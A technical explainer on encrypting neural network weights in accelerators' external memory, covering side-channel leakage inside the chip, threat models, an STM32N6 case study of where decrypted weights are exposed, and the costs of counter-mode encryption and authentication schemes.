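# Encrypting neural network weights in external memory, and what it leaves exposed inside the chip

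## How an accelerator uses weights and what can be measured from outside

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a long list of learned numbers. Devices that run neural networks, from cameras and drones to servers, usually store the weights in memory chips beside the processor, where anyone who opens the case can try to read them. To protect the weights, a manufacturer can encrypt them in memory and decrypt them only inside the processor. This protects against someone who reads the memory, but not against someone who measures the processor's current or electromagnetic emissions, because both depend on the numbers inside it, including the decrypted weights. Makers of smart cards have faced the same problem with cryptographic keys since the 1990s, and most of the ideas for assessing it come from their field.

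### Weights and the sums they enter

A network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list on. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attempts to extract networks through physical measurements, illustrate the basic step with a unit that has three inputs:

$$c = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + b$$

The $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values are weights, and $b$ is a learned constant called a bias. From here on, "weights" includes biases. The sum then goes through an activation function, a simple nonlinear step. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. Training is the long process that sets the weights. Inference means running the trained network on a new input, with the weights fixed.

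Hardware builds the sum one term at a time. It multiplies a weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, an operation called multiply-accumulate. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, describe a total that starts at zero and changes by one product at each step. If $s_k$ is the total after step $k$, then

$$s_k = s_{k-1} + x_k w_k$$

A neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. With inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, the running total goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, then to 0.75, and a bias of 0.1 brings it to 0.85. Matrix multiplication consists of many such sums and accounts for most of a network's arithmetic and running time. An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to do matrix multiplication quickly, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or a more specialised design like Google's TPU. Each intermediate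 total depends on a weight, and the chip has to hold that total somewhere, if only for a single clock cycle.

### Why the weights come from outside the chip

At 16 bits, a common precision, each weight takes up two bytes. The weights of a Llama model with 7 billion of them therefore need about 14 GB, which *Technology solutions targeting the performance of gen-AI inference in resource constrained platforms* (2026) puts beyond the ordinary memory of a smartphone. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give 350 GB for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*) and would need about 2,000 GB at the same precision.

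An accelerator has far less memory on the chip than outside it. NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* lists 126 MB of shared on-chip cache and up to 180 GB of memory outside the processor die. The 14 GB model is more than a hundred times too big for that cache. Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler* describes a Google accelerator for embedded devices that has roughly 8 MB of on-chip memory, part of which goes to the program. In one of its examples, two networks share this memory, and 2.49 MiB of the second network's weights fit on the chip while the other 4.25 MiB stay outside. The compiler places each layer's weights either entirely on the chip or entirely outside, in which case the chip fetches them at run time.

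Most weights are stored in external memory, meaning memory outside the accelerator chip, such as flash or DRAM, which the chip reaches over a bus. Designers would rather avoid these accesses because, according to Patel and Singh, one access to off-chip DRAM uses about 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip uses a few. Some accelerators keep all their weights in on-chip memory for this reason, but they are exceptions, and the largest models don't fit even in the memory packaged next to a GPU. *FLINT* (2026), a proposal for adding flash memory to that package, gives the capacity of this memory as 80 to 192 GB for recent high-end GPUs, and NVIDIA gives up to 288 GB for its newer Rubin chip. At 16 bits per weight, Mistral's model would need seven Rubin chips just to hold it.

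The high-bandwidth memory in these packages sits on separate dies, so it is external memory in the sense used here, but the wires to it run inside the package and are much harder to reach than tracks on a circuit board. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) notes that some security designs for GPUs treat it as trusted, as if it were on the chip.

Accelerators load weights in fairly similar ways across designs. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes the process in a TPU. The chip copies a block of weights from high-bandwidth memory into an on-chip buffer, then loads it into a grid of arithmetic units, 128 by 128 in most versions. Inputs then stream through the grid. Each unit multiplies its weight by the arriving input, adds the total from the unit above, and passes the new total to the unit below. Registers, which each hold one number,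 keep the values between clock cycles.

A language model that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time has to load its weights again at every step. According to the same guide, 32 TPU chips sharing a model of 200 billion weights need about 10 milliseconds to load them all, so each step takes at least that long. Every weight therefore crosses the memory connection and enters the arithmetic repeatedly while the device is in use.

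### Encryption ends where the arithmetic begins

Symmetric encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and the same key unscrambles it. The key is short: 128 or 256 bits for AES, the standard cipher. Without it, the scrambled data should look like random bits, however much of it there is. (How to apply a cipher to a memory full of weights is a matter of encryption modes.)

Ordinary multiplication gives wrong results on encrypted numbers, because encryption doesn't preserve their size or order. For example, suppose a toy cipher uses the key 1100 to flip the first two bits of a four-bit number. It encrypts 5, or 0101 in binary, as 1001, or 9. Doubling 9 gives 18, but a four-bit register keeps only the last four bits, 0010. Flipping the first two bits back gives 1110, or 14, instead of 10. A real cipher mixes the bits far more thoroughly, so the errors are worse. Homomorphic encryption schemes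 do allow computing on encrypted numbers, but they replace the ordinary arithmetic that accelerators are built for. A conventional accelerator needs the unencrypted weights, so it has a decryption engine, a circuit that decrypts the weights as they enter the chip.

### Power, fields and bits

Nearly all digital chips use a technology called CMOS, in which a wire or a register bit stores a one or a zero as the presence or absence of electric charge. Peeters, Standaert and Quisquater (2007), in *Power and Electromagnetic Analysis*, break down where the energy goes. A little seeps through transistors that are doing nothing. A little more passes during the short moment when a switching gate conducts on both sides. The largest share, and the one that matters here, goes into charging and discharging the small capacitances of gates and wires each time a bit changes. The average power for this share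 is

$$P_{\text{dyn}} = C_L \, V_{DD}^2 \, P_{0\to1} \, f$$

where $C_L$ is the capacitance, $V_{DD}$ the supply voltage, $f$ the clock frequency, and $P_{0\to1}$ the probability that the bit goes from zero to one in a given cycle. The designer fixes the first three. The last depends on the data. A bit that stays put costs almost nothing, a bit that flips costs a small gulp of current, and the total rises and falls with the number of flips. Moving charge also produces a changing magnetic field, in proportion to the current, so the electromagnetic emission carries the same information. It can even carry it more cleanly, since a power reading adds up the whole chip while a field can belong mainly to one part of it.

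A side channel is a by-product of computing that carries information about the data, and a trace is one recording of it made while the chip runs. Leakage is the dependence of the side channel on secret data. Running time is also a side channel, but a weak one here. Lee and colleagues point out that accelerators mostly use circuits that take a fixed number of cycles whatever values they process, which leaves only coarse timing patterns, such as how long a whole layer takes.

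Two simple counts model the leakage. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of ones in its binary form. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 3. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that change when one replaces the other. Going from 13 (1101) to 6 (0110) changes the first, third and fourth bits, so the distance is 3, although the Hamming weight of 6 is 2. Hamming distance is more general and follows directly from the physics of switching. It equals the Hamming weight of the new value when the wires return to all zeros before each new value, as they do on some buses.

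The weight affects how many bits flip. For example, a register might hold a running total of 4 (0100) when the next input is 3. If the weight is 2, the new total is 10 (1010) and three bits flip. If the weight is 1, the new total is 7 (0111) and two bits flip. The input and the earlier total are the same in both cases, so the difference in current comes from the weight alone. Encrypting the weight in external memory doesn't remove this difference, because the chip decrypts the weight before using it.

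Counting flips is a crude way to predict power use, but it works surprisingly well on simple chips. Peeters and colleagues compared predictions with measured power on an 8-bit microcontroller and found a correlation of 0.975, where 1 would be a perfect match. Accounting for the extra energy it takes to charge a wire rather than discharge it raised the correlation to 0.985. Unlike a microcontroller, which does one thing at a time, an accelerator runs hundreds or thousands of multiply-accumulate units at once, and a measurement from outside picks up their sum.

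### Correlation analysis

Kocher, Jaffe and Jun introduced the statistical use of such small differences in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999). Their main example was a smart card running DES, the standard cipher of the time, and they reported extracting keys from almost 50 products. *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, by Brier, Clavier and Olivier (2004), introduced the version of the method that most work on neural networks uses.

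An attacker who has many traces and knows the input behind each can find the secret by testing guesses. For each possible value of a small piece of the secret, the attacker works out from the inputs what the chip would have computed, then uses a Hamming model to predict the current. The guess whose predictions most closely track the measurements is probably right. The strength of the cipher does not protect the secret, because the attacker can guess each piece separately. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, too many to try, but it consists of 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, which makes 4,096 guesses in all.

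How clearly the right guess stands out depends on noise. Brier and colleagues derive the correlation to expect for it:

$$\rho = \frac{a\,\sigma_H}{\sqrt{a^2\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_b^2}}$$

Here $a$ is the current per flipped bit, $\sigma_H$ is the spread in the number of flips from one input to the next, and $\sigma_b$ is the spread of everything else, including the activity of other circuits. With no noise the correlation is 1. If the noise spreads ten times as widely as the signal, the correlation drops to about 0.1. It never reaches zero, and averaging over more traces shrinks the effect of chance, so someone with enough traces can still use a faint correlation. Kocher and colleagues noted in their first paper that weakening the signal or adding noise raises the number of traces needed, perhaps to an infeasible number, but does not remove the current's dependence on the data. Removing it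 takes a different approach, such as masking, which splits each secret into random parts so that no single value in the chip can be predicted from a guess.

For neural networks, the weights take the place of the key, since a multiply-accumulate mixes a known input with a fixed secret much as the first step of a cipher does. Lee and colleagues list several differences, including that a network can have billions of secret weights while a cipher has one short key, that the activity of parallel units overlaps, and that every network has its own structure while a cipher is a public standard. Experiments are needed to determine how far the analogy holds on real accelerators.

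### What a stolen model is worth

Weights are expensive to produce. Patel and Singh cite estimates that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. Franzen reports that Mistral trained its Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs for roughly two months, which works out to nearly 6 million GPU-hours. (Mistral announced in advance that it would publish these weights, so the figure shows how much computing training takes, not the value of keeping those weights secret.) Training also requires carefully prepared data and skilled people. Someone who copies the weights avoids nearly all of this. Physical theft is a concern because, as Qaiss and colleagues observe, companies increasingly run their models on devices such as smart cameras and vehicles, which are held by users they may have no reason to trust.

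An attacker can also use a copy of the network to make adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to give a wrong answer. The attacker can search for such changes in private, as often as needed, and then try them on the original. Knowing the weights helps with sabotage as well. Random errors in a few weights rarely matter much, but Lee and colleagues describe research in which 10 to 20 bit flips, chosen with full knowledge of the network, were enough to reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing.

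An attacker needs the actual weights to choose which bits to flip. But a functional copy, meaning a model that behaves about as well as the original, may be enough to run a rival product or prepare adversarial examples, even if none of its weights is exactly right. A defence that prevents exact recovery of every bit can therefore still fail to stop those two uses.

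## Tracing where the weights are readable and naming the adversary

Even strong encryption of external memory does not protect copies of the weights held elsewhere, so the first task in protecting a model is to list every place where its weights exist unencrypted and work out who could observe each one. Some are easy to overlook, such as a file on a developer's laptop or a buffer that a program uses for less than a millisecond.

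### Adversaries outside and inside the chip

Lee and colleagues classify hardware attackers by which parts of the system a designer can still trust. In one scenario the attacker can reach the memory and the bus but can't observe the accelerator. In the other, the accelerator itself is open to observation. (They also cover malicious circuits that someone adds during design or manufacture, a supply-chain problem that needs different defences.)

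An attacker who can reach only the external components may still get all the weights if they are stored there unencrypted. DRAM keeps its contents for a short time after the power goes off, so an attacker can sometimes read it by interfering with the restart or moving the chip to another machine. Lee and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on a commercial accelerator for embedded devices. The model was in the host processor's memory, and the attackers, who knew the storage format, rebuilt a working network despite some bit errors. If the memory had been encrypted, they would have recovered only random-looking bits.

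Even when the data is encrypted, someone who monitors the bus can see the address, direction and time of each transfer. Each layer writes results that the next one reads, so this traffic shows where layers begin and end. Researchers have used it to work out a network's architecture, meaning the number, types and sizes of its layers, but it doesn't reveal the weights.

Memory encryption doesn't protect against attacks on the chip itself. An attacker who can observe the chip usually measures its power draw or emissions, which can leave the device intact, but some attackers open the package and make contact with the internal wiring. Researchers have also read data left in the on-chip memory of general-purpose processors after the power went off, and Lee and colleagues think similar methods could work on accelerators.

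An attacker can sometimes observe a chip without being near it. Some processors report their power use through a software interface, and researchers have used such an interface to take measurements remotely. Other researchers have used FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits, which some cloud providers let several customers share. On a shared FPGA, one customer's circuit can pick up the effects of another's activity. A designer therefore has to consider what each person can measure as well as who can touch the hardware.

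Software on the host processor is another risk, which Lee and colleagues treat separately from attacks on the accelerator. An attacker who takes over the operating system may be able to read whatever the host sends to the accelerator, including any unencrypted weights, without having to measure anything.

### What published attacks assume

According to Horváth and colleagues, researchers studying attacks that use physical measurements usually assume that the attacker is close to the device, can record and analyse its power draw or emissions, and has an identical device to practise on. They also assume that the device has no countermeasures.

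Recovering weights requires more, because the attacker has to know both the network's inputs, which correlation analysis needs, and its architecture, which determines what the chip multiplies and in what order. Horváth and colleagues list eleven works that try to recover weights, all of which assume known inputs. Seven also assume a known architecture, while the other four first work it out from measurements. Two assume that the attacker knows the accelerator's hardware design as well. Some attacks need the attacker to choose the inputs carefully, which is a stronger assumption than knowing them.

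An identical device matters more for profiled attacks than for plain correlation analysis, which can work from a count of bit flips. In a profiled attack, the attacker first records traces from the identical device while it processes known data, learns what they look like, and then applies this to the target. Lee and colleagues point out that this reduces the number of measurements needed on the target, and that an attacker can often buy a matching device from ordinary shops.

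Horváth and colleagues call these assumptions strong and say that researchers rarely examine them critically. A successful laboratory attack therefore doesn't prove that any product is vulnerable. But the assumptions offer limited reassurance, because they stop an attack only while at least one of them is false. Keeping the architecture secret, for example, may not help much, since most deployed networks follow one of a limited number of common designs. An unusual type of layer could make profiling fail, but only until someone identifies it.

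### Customers' devices and guarded servers

A device in a customer's hands meets most of the assumptions. The owner can open it, run it for as long as they like and buy another to practise on. They can often control the inputs too, although a camera's owner knows what is in front of the lens better than the exact numbers that reach the network. The attacker may also be someone other than the owner. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who measures the emissions of a portable ultrasound machine to steal its model.

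A guarded building keeps strangers away from the chip, but not the people who run the building. Horváth and colleagues count cloud providers among the possible adversaries, so a company that puts its weights on rented hardware has to decide how far it trusts the provider and its staff. A technician with an ordinary user account knows the inputs they send and can get near the chip to measure it, whereas a remote customer usually can't measure the chip, and a technician without an account may not know what other people are sending. For most servers, though, compromised host software is probably a more pressing concern than physical access, because an attacker can use it from a distance and may get exact copies of the weights.

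A manufacturer normally puts the same weights in every unit, so one successful extraction exposes the model in all of them. In a 2023 security bulletin about its STM32 chips, STMicroelectronics argues that physical attacks usually have much less impact than remote ones, because they reach only the few devices an attacker can get hold of. This is a fair point about secrets that differ between devices, but it doesn't hold for shared weights. The company adds that the impact depends on how sensitive the information is.

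### The path of the weights in the STM32N6

The STM32N6 is a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, for products such as smart cameras. It combines an ordinary processor, the Arm Cortex-M55, with an accelerator, the ST Neural-ART. Its documentation is detailed enough for a reader to trace the weights from the developer's computer to the multipliers.

The weights start out unencrypted. In STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU on STM32N6*, a worked example with a small digit-recognition network, the compiler writes the weights to a plain file. A script sends the file to a development board, where the accelerator encrypts the weights and returns them. The script keeps the original file as a backup, and an intermediate file also holds the complete model. Anyone who can read the files on the computer used for this process can copy the weights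 without touching the product.

The weights can also be briefly exposed in flash. STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU*, the main guide to the feature, describes one method that writes the unencrypted weights to flash before replacing them with the encrypted version. The company's encryption tool avoids this by using on-chip cache. A manufacturer that writes its own tool should do the same, or at least encrypt the weights in a trusted place.

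In the finished product, external flash holds the encrypted weights. During inference, circuits called stream engines fetch the weights and decrypt them as they arrive, which adds only three or four clock cycles of delay. According to *Neural-ART accelerator™ (NPU)*, a chapter of the chip's reference manual, the cipher is in the interface between the accelerator and the system bus. The weights are readable from that point on. They pass through the stream engine's buffer and a configurable switch, and for some models through a decompression unit, before they reach a buffer beside the multiply-accumulate units. The accelerator's four convolution units can each do 72 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers per cycle, 288 in total, and their activity overlaps in any outside measurement.

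The weight encryption leaves out several things that could help an attacker. Activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, stay unencrypted. The cipher circuit can encrypt them, but the company's tools don't support this. Since attacks on weights usually need known inputs, keeping activations in on-chip memory where possible is safer. The program that controls the accelerator also stays unencrypted, although it reflects the architecture. The chip can decrypt an encrypted boot image through a separate mechanism, but STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6xx security guidance for SESIP level 3 certification* (2025) makes this optional. The company also recommends leaving some configuration parameters unencrypted for speed.

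### Layers that run in software

The compiler divides the network's work into steps called epochs, some of which can run on the Cortex-M55 processor instead of the accelerator. The accelerator works with 8-bit integers, so layers that still use floating-point numbers run on the processor, according to STMicroelectronics' *How to validate a neural network on STM32N6*.

The processor can't decrypt the weights for these layers, so the compiler adds epochs in which the accelerator decrypts them and writes them to a region of activation memory, where the processor can read them directly. In the same guide, STMicroelectronics states that decrypted data are "never accessible outside of the NPU unencrypted" (the NPU is the accelerator). That statement fits layers that run entirely on the accelerator, but it is wrong for software layers that have weights.

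How much this matters depends on the model and the memory layout. In the digit-recognition example, only one of 16 epochs runs in software. It computes softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and has no weights, so it exposes none. A network with a large floating-point layer could expose all of that layer's weights. The example places its activations in on-chip memory, but its memory map also includes 32 MB of external RAM. If the decrypted weights end up there, they cross the external bus, where the attacker the encryption was meant to stop can read them.

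Before shipping, developers can check for this in the compiler's report, which lists the software epochs and the memory that the network uses. Converting every layer with weights to 8-bit integers should remove most of the problem. Where a software layer is unavoidable, its decrypted weights should stay in on-chip memory that only trusted software can read. STMicroelectronics describes the use of this region as temporary but mentions no step to erase it afterwards, so developers should add one.

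These extra epochs also show that the accelerator will write decrypted weights to ordinary memory if programmed to, so confidentiality depends on who controls the program. *System security*, another chapter of the reference manual, warns that software with access to the accelerator's configuration port can access any data the accelerator can. The firewalls in front of such ports reset to their most permissive setting, and the product's trusted software has to tighten them. Signed boot images also help, because the chip won't start unsigned ones once the manufacturer locks it.

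### What "no easy way" covers

STMicroelectronics also says that there is "no easy way" to retrieve decrypted data as they flow through the accelerator. Its only example is the lack of a debugging route. It makes no claim about power draw or electromagnetic emissions.

Even protection against debugging depends on how the manufacturer sets up the chip. According to the STMicroelectronics certification guidance, a locked chip starts with all debugging features off, but its software can turn some back on unless the manufacturer has also blown certain fuses. A manufacturer that doesn't need debugging in the field should blow those fuses.

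The company's wider policy on physical attacks is more cautious than the phrase suggests. Its 2023 bulletin classifies power and electromagnetic analysis as physical attacks, and STMicroelectronics advises customers to assume that any feature without certified resistance to such attacks is not resistant. The chip does have certificates. TrustCB's *SESIP certificates* lists the STM32N65x at level 3 of SESIP, a security evaluation scheme for connected devices, and PSA Certified's *STM32N65x Arm®‑based 32-bit MCU* (2025) records level 3 under a separate scheme.

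A certificate for the chip doesn't cover every circuit on it, however. For cryptography with side-channel protection, the guidance directs manufacturers to a secure AES engine and an accelerator for public-key cryptography, but not to the Neural-ART's cipher. *System security* mentions side-channel protection for those two units and for the engines that decrypt external memory for the rest of the chip, but describes the Neural-ART's encryption engines only as "low-latency". The security target defines what the evaluators certified. Unless it lists the Neural-ART's cipher, a manufacturer should assume that the cipher has no certified resistance to power or electromagnetic analysis.

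This means only that the company hasn't promised that weights can't be extracted from an STM32N6, not that anyone can extract them. A certified cipher would protect only the decryption step.

For a product that uses the STM32N6, the full list looks like this:

| Location | Form of the weights | Who could observe them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's computer and its link to the board | Unencrypted | Anyone with access to the computer or the link |
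| External flash during setup | Briefly unencrypted with one method | Anyone who can read the flash at that moment |
| External flash in the finished product | Encrypted | Anyone who opens the device, but only in encrypted form |
| Bus between flash and chip | Encrypted | Anyone who can monitor the bus, but only in encrypted form, with addresses and timing visible |
| Cipher in the accelerator's bus interface | Changing from encrypted to unencrypted | Someone who can measure power or emissions |
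| Accelerator's switch and buffers | Unencrypted | Someone who can measure the chip or probe inside it; software that controls the accelerator |
| Multiply-accumulate units | Unencrypted, combined with inputs | Someone who can measure the chip |
| Activation memory for software layers | Unencrypted | Software with access to that memory; if it is external RAM, also anyone who can read the RAM or the bus |
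| Cortex-M55 while it runs software layers | Unencrypted | Privileged software; someone who can measure the chip |

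## Encrypting the external memory

An attacker with access to a device's external memory can read the memory chip or listen on the bus. They can also alter data or carry out a replay attack, in which they record valid data and put it back after the device has replaced it with newer data. Encryption keeps the attacker from understanding the data they read or intercept. Detecting altered and replayed data requires further checks, which can slow an accelerator considerably.

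A company that worries only about copying might skip those checks, but an attacker could then sabotage the network by altering its weights. The attacker may not have to open the case. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which software flipped about 20 chosen bits of a network in DRAM within 100 seconds by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of the memory.

### Counter mode, step by step

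AES encrypts 128 bits at a time, which is 16 weights of 8 bits each. The simplest way to use it, electronic codebook mode, encrypts every block directly with the same key, so identical blocks give identical ciphertexts. Networks often contain many zeros, so an attacker could spot the all-zero blocks and other repeated patterns. This mode is also slow, because the chip can't start decrypting a block until the block arrives.

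Most designs for accelerators use counter mode instead, which Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, describe for this setting. AES never touches the weights in this mode. It produces a stream of random-looking bits, the keystream, which the chip combines with the weights:

1. The chip joins the block's address to a version number, which goes up by one each time the chip writes to that address.
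2. AES encrypts this combined number with the secret key. The result is 128 bits of keystream.
3. To encrypt, the chip flips every data bit that lines up with a 1 in the keystream. This operation is XOR, written ⊕.
4. To decrypt, the chip computes the same keystream again and flips the same bits back.

With $P$ for the data, $C$ for the ciphertext and $K$ for the key, this gives

$$C = P \oplus \text{AES}_K(\text{address} \,\|\, \text{version}), \qquad P = C \oplus \text{AES}_K(\text{address} \,\|\, \text{version})$$

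where ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. For example, take a four-bit weight of 5, or 0101. If the keystream at its address is 1100, the memory holds 1001. If the same weight also occurs at an address where the keystream is 0110, the memory holds 0011 there, and nothing shows that the two weights are equal. The address and the version number needn't be secret, because nobody can compute the keystream without the key. The chip knows both before the data arrives, so it can prepare the keystream while it waits for the memory, and only the quick XOR remains to be done.

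Counter mode must never use the same keystream for two different pieces of data. Suppose the chip encrypts 5 (0101) and 3 (0011) with the same keystream, 1100. The ciphertexts are 1001 and 1111. XORing them gives 0110, the same result as XORing 5 and 3. The keystream cancels out, so anyone who knows or guesses one value can work out the other. This is why the version number has to change with every write.

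This rule is easy to follow for weights, because inference only reads them. *Securator*, a 2023 design for a protected accelerator by Shrivastava and Sarangi, fixes the version number of the weights at 1. But if a manufacturer updates the model and writes the new weights to the same addresses with the same key and version number, anyone who kept the old ciphertext can XOR it with the new one. An update therefore needs a new version number or a new key. *Securator* makes a new key for every run, which suits DRAM because the device has to refill it at each start. Flash has to stay readable across restarts, so a device that runs its model from flash needs a lasting key and a version number that changes with each update.

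### Detecting altered and replayed data

Counter mode alone does not protect against tampering. In the example above, an attacker who flips the first bit of the ciphertext 1001 gets 0001, which the chip decrypts to 1101, or 13 instead of 5. The attacker can choose which bit to change without knowing either value.

To detect altered data, the chip uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that it computes from the data and a secret key. The chip stores a tag for each block it writes. When it reads the block back, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. An attacker without the key can't compute a valid tag for altered data. If the calculation also includes the block's address, an attacker can't move a valid block and its tag to another place, such as a different layer, without being detected.

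If the tag were computed from the block alone, an old block with its old tag would still pass the check, so the calculation includes the version number too. But if the version numbers are also in external memory, the attacker can restore an old block, its old tag and its old version number together. The usual defense is a Merkle tree. The chip computes a code for each group of version numbers, then a code for each group of those codes, and so on up to a single value, the root, which it stores on the chip. Restoring an old version number changes the codes computed from it, so they no longer match the root. However, the chip may have to fetch several levels of the tree to check one block.

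An accelerator can often avoid the tree. It reads and writes data in a fixed order, so it can work out on the chip how often it has written to each address. Weights are simpler still, because an attacker could only replay an earlier model, which they might want to do if the update fixed a flaw. One version number for the whole model would be enough to prevent this, if it can only increase and is kept in on-chip storage that survives a restart.

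Some designs use checks with less overhead than a MAC. They use the sum of a row of weights as a checksum, or replace the least significant bit of each weight with a parity bit, which takes up no extra memory. Lee and colleagues warn that an attacker can get past these checks by flipping several bits or the check bits themselves. Encrypting the check bits along with the weights makes this harder, but a MAC is safer if the accelerator can handle the overhead.

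### How many encryption engines a memory needs

Encryption has to keep up with the memory, or the accelerator will stall until weights arrive. Xuan and colleagues list three AES circuits. The fastest is pipelined, meaning it works on several blocks at different stages at once. It finishes a 16-byte block every clock cycle and uses 78,800 logic gates. A smaller circuit takes 11 cycles per block and uses 9,200 gates, and the smallest takes 336 cycles and uses 3,000 gates.

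At 1 GHz, the pipelined circuit produces 16 GB of keystream per second. A memory that delivers 100 GB/s would need seven of these circuits (100 ÷ 16 = 6.25), with about 550,000 gates in total. The 11-cycle circuit produces only about 1.45 GB/s, so the same memory would need 69 of them, with about 635,000 gates in total. The small circuits therefore make sense for slow flash but not for fast memory.

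The pipelined circuit uses 165 picojoules per block, so encrypting 100 GB/s takes about 1 watt. Server accelerators need far more bandwidth. At 16 bits per weight, each of the 32 TPU chips in the earlier example reads about 1,250 GB/s, which would take 79 engines and nearly 13 watts. Designs that trust the memory inside the accelerator's package avoid using this power, but they depend on nobody tapping the wires there.

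Having too few encryption engines can slow inference severely. In *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021), Zuo, Hua and colleagues simulated a GPU modelled on NVIDIA's GTX 480. Its memory bus carried more than 160 GB/s, but its six encryption engines could handle only 8 GB/s each, or 48 GB/s in total. Encrypting everything made inference on three image-recognition networks take 39% to 60% longer. Counter mode was no faster than direct encryption in their tests, because the GPU also had to fetch the counters from memory. A design that gives all the weights one fixed version number would avoid those fetches.

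Zuo and colleagues thought more engines would take up too much area, since each occupied over a square millimetre of the chip. That argument is weaker now, because Shrivastava and Sarangi put an AES engine at about 0.004 square millimetres in a newer, 8-nanometre process. The circuits differ, so the comparison is inexact, but engines have clearly become much smaller. But memory also keeps getting faster, and Lee and colleagues expect the area and energy of many parallel engines to remain a problem.

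### Encrypting only the most important weights

SEAL, a scheme by Zuo and colleagues, encrypts about half the weights. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image recognition, each row of weights multiplies one channel of the layer's input. SEAL adds up the absolute values in each row and encrypts the half of the rows with the largest sums, because large weights usually affect the output most. It also encrypts the input channels that those rows multiply. Otherwise an attacker who could see a layer's inputs and outputs might solve for the hidden weights. For the same reason, SEAL fully encrypts a few layers near the network's input and output.

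This made the simulated GPU 1.34 to 1.4 times as fast as with full encryption. To test the security, Zuo and colleagues played an attacker who had the unencrypted weights, knew the architecture and had 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. The attacker made 40,000 more images from these, had the device label them, and used the results to train the missing weights. Without encryption, the attacker has the original network, which was about 94% accurate. With all the weights encrypted, the attacker's retrained copy was 75% accurate. Encrypting 20% of the weights gave a copy that was 80% accurate, and encrypting 40% or more gave almost the same accuracy as full encryption. Once SEAL encrypted at least half the weights, adversarial examples made with the copy also worked no better on the original than they did under full encryption, which is why Zuo and colleagues chose that proportion.

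These tests measure how good a functional copy the attacker can make, not whether the weights are secret. In most layers, the attacker can read half of the weights exactly. The result also depends on the attacker's data and training method, and it comes from only three fairly small networks trained on one set of small images. *DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) repeated the test on one of these networks with the same settings and also found that encrypting half the weights was enough. But an attacker with more images, or a better way of using the known weights, might make a better copy, and once the memory contents have been read out, the manufacturer can't protect the exposed weights by encrypting them.

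Other designs encrypt even less. *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposes changing only about 20 weights per layer in ResNet-101, an image-recognition network. The method selects the weights whose changes would do the most damage, so that a stolen copy would misclassify its inputs. It is meant for hardware that computes inside non-volatile memory, where decrypting means rewriting the memory cells, which slowly wears them out. That is a good reason to change few weights, but all the others remain readable, and the protection depends on the thief being unable to repair the copy.

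Che and Wang keep the order of the weights secret instead. They shuffle the values within each small filter but leave them visible, and encrypt only the information needed to restore the order, which is about a tenth of the data. In their retraining test, this protected the network as well as full encryption did, but again the evidence comes from one kind of attack on one network.

Lee and colleagues note that many of these lower-overhead methods lack a theoretical guarantee of security. Full encryption has one as long as the cipher is sound, the keystreams never repeat and the key stays secret. A manufacturer that can fit enough encryption engines on a chip should encrypt all the weights, and use partial encryption only when the engines would be too slow to handle all the weights.

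### Authenticating blocks, tiles or whole layers

An 8-byte MAC for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to the memory traffic. Using one MAC for every 512 bytes would add only 1.6%, but the chip has to fetch the whole block that a MAC covers to check any part of it. Accelerators process data in rectangular pieces called tiles. If a tile covers half of one authentication block and half of the next, the chip must load both blocks in full. One layer may also write its results in tiles of one shape while the next layer reads them in tiles of another. Lee and colleagues cite work in which the best choice of tiles and blocks made the same accelerator up to 33% faster.

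Securator uses one code per layer, so the chip doesn't have to store codes for individual blocks. As the chip reads or writes each 64-byte block, it computes a 32-byte hash and XORs it into a running total. When the next layer has read everything, the total for the data read must match the total for the data written. Each hash includes the layer and the block's position, so the check also catches two swapped blocks, which XOR alone would miss because it gives the same result in any order. A small circuit generates the version numbers from three parameters that describe the order of access.

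In simulation, Securator ran 20.56% faster than TNPU, an earlier design that checks every block. Shrivastava and Sarangi found TNPU 27% slower than an unprotected chip, which would make Securator roughly 12% slower than an unprotected chip, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of networks. They also built an FPGA prototype to show that the parts fit into an existing accelerator, not to measure speed.

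Securator can't handle networks whose memory accesses depend on the data. This matters for mixture-of-experts language models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A check over a whole layer would fail whenever the chip skipped part of that layer, so such a model would probably need a separate code for each expert.

*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines codes for blocks, layers and the whole model. The paper compares this design with two others on a simulated server chip, modelled on Google's first TPU, and a simulated phone chip. One follows SGX, Intel's system for protected memory, and uses a tree. The other, MGX, works out the version numbers on the chip.

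| Design | Data per code | Slowdown, server chip | Slowdown, phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, with tree | 64 bytes | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| SGX-style, with tree | 512 bytes | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| MGX, no tree | 64 bytes | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| MGX, no tree | 512 bytes | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| SeDA | One layer | Under 1% | Close to zero |

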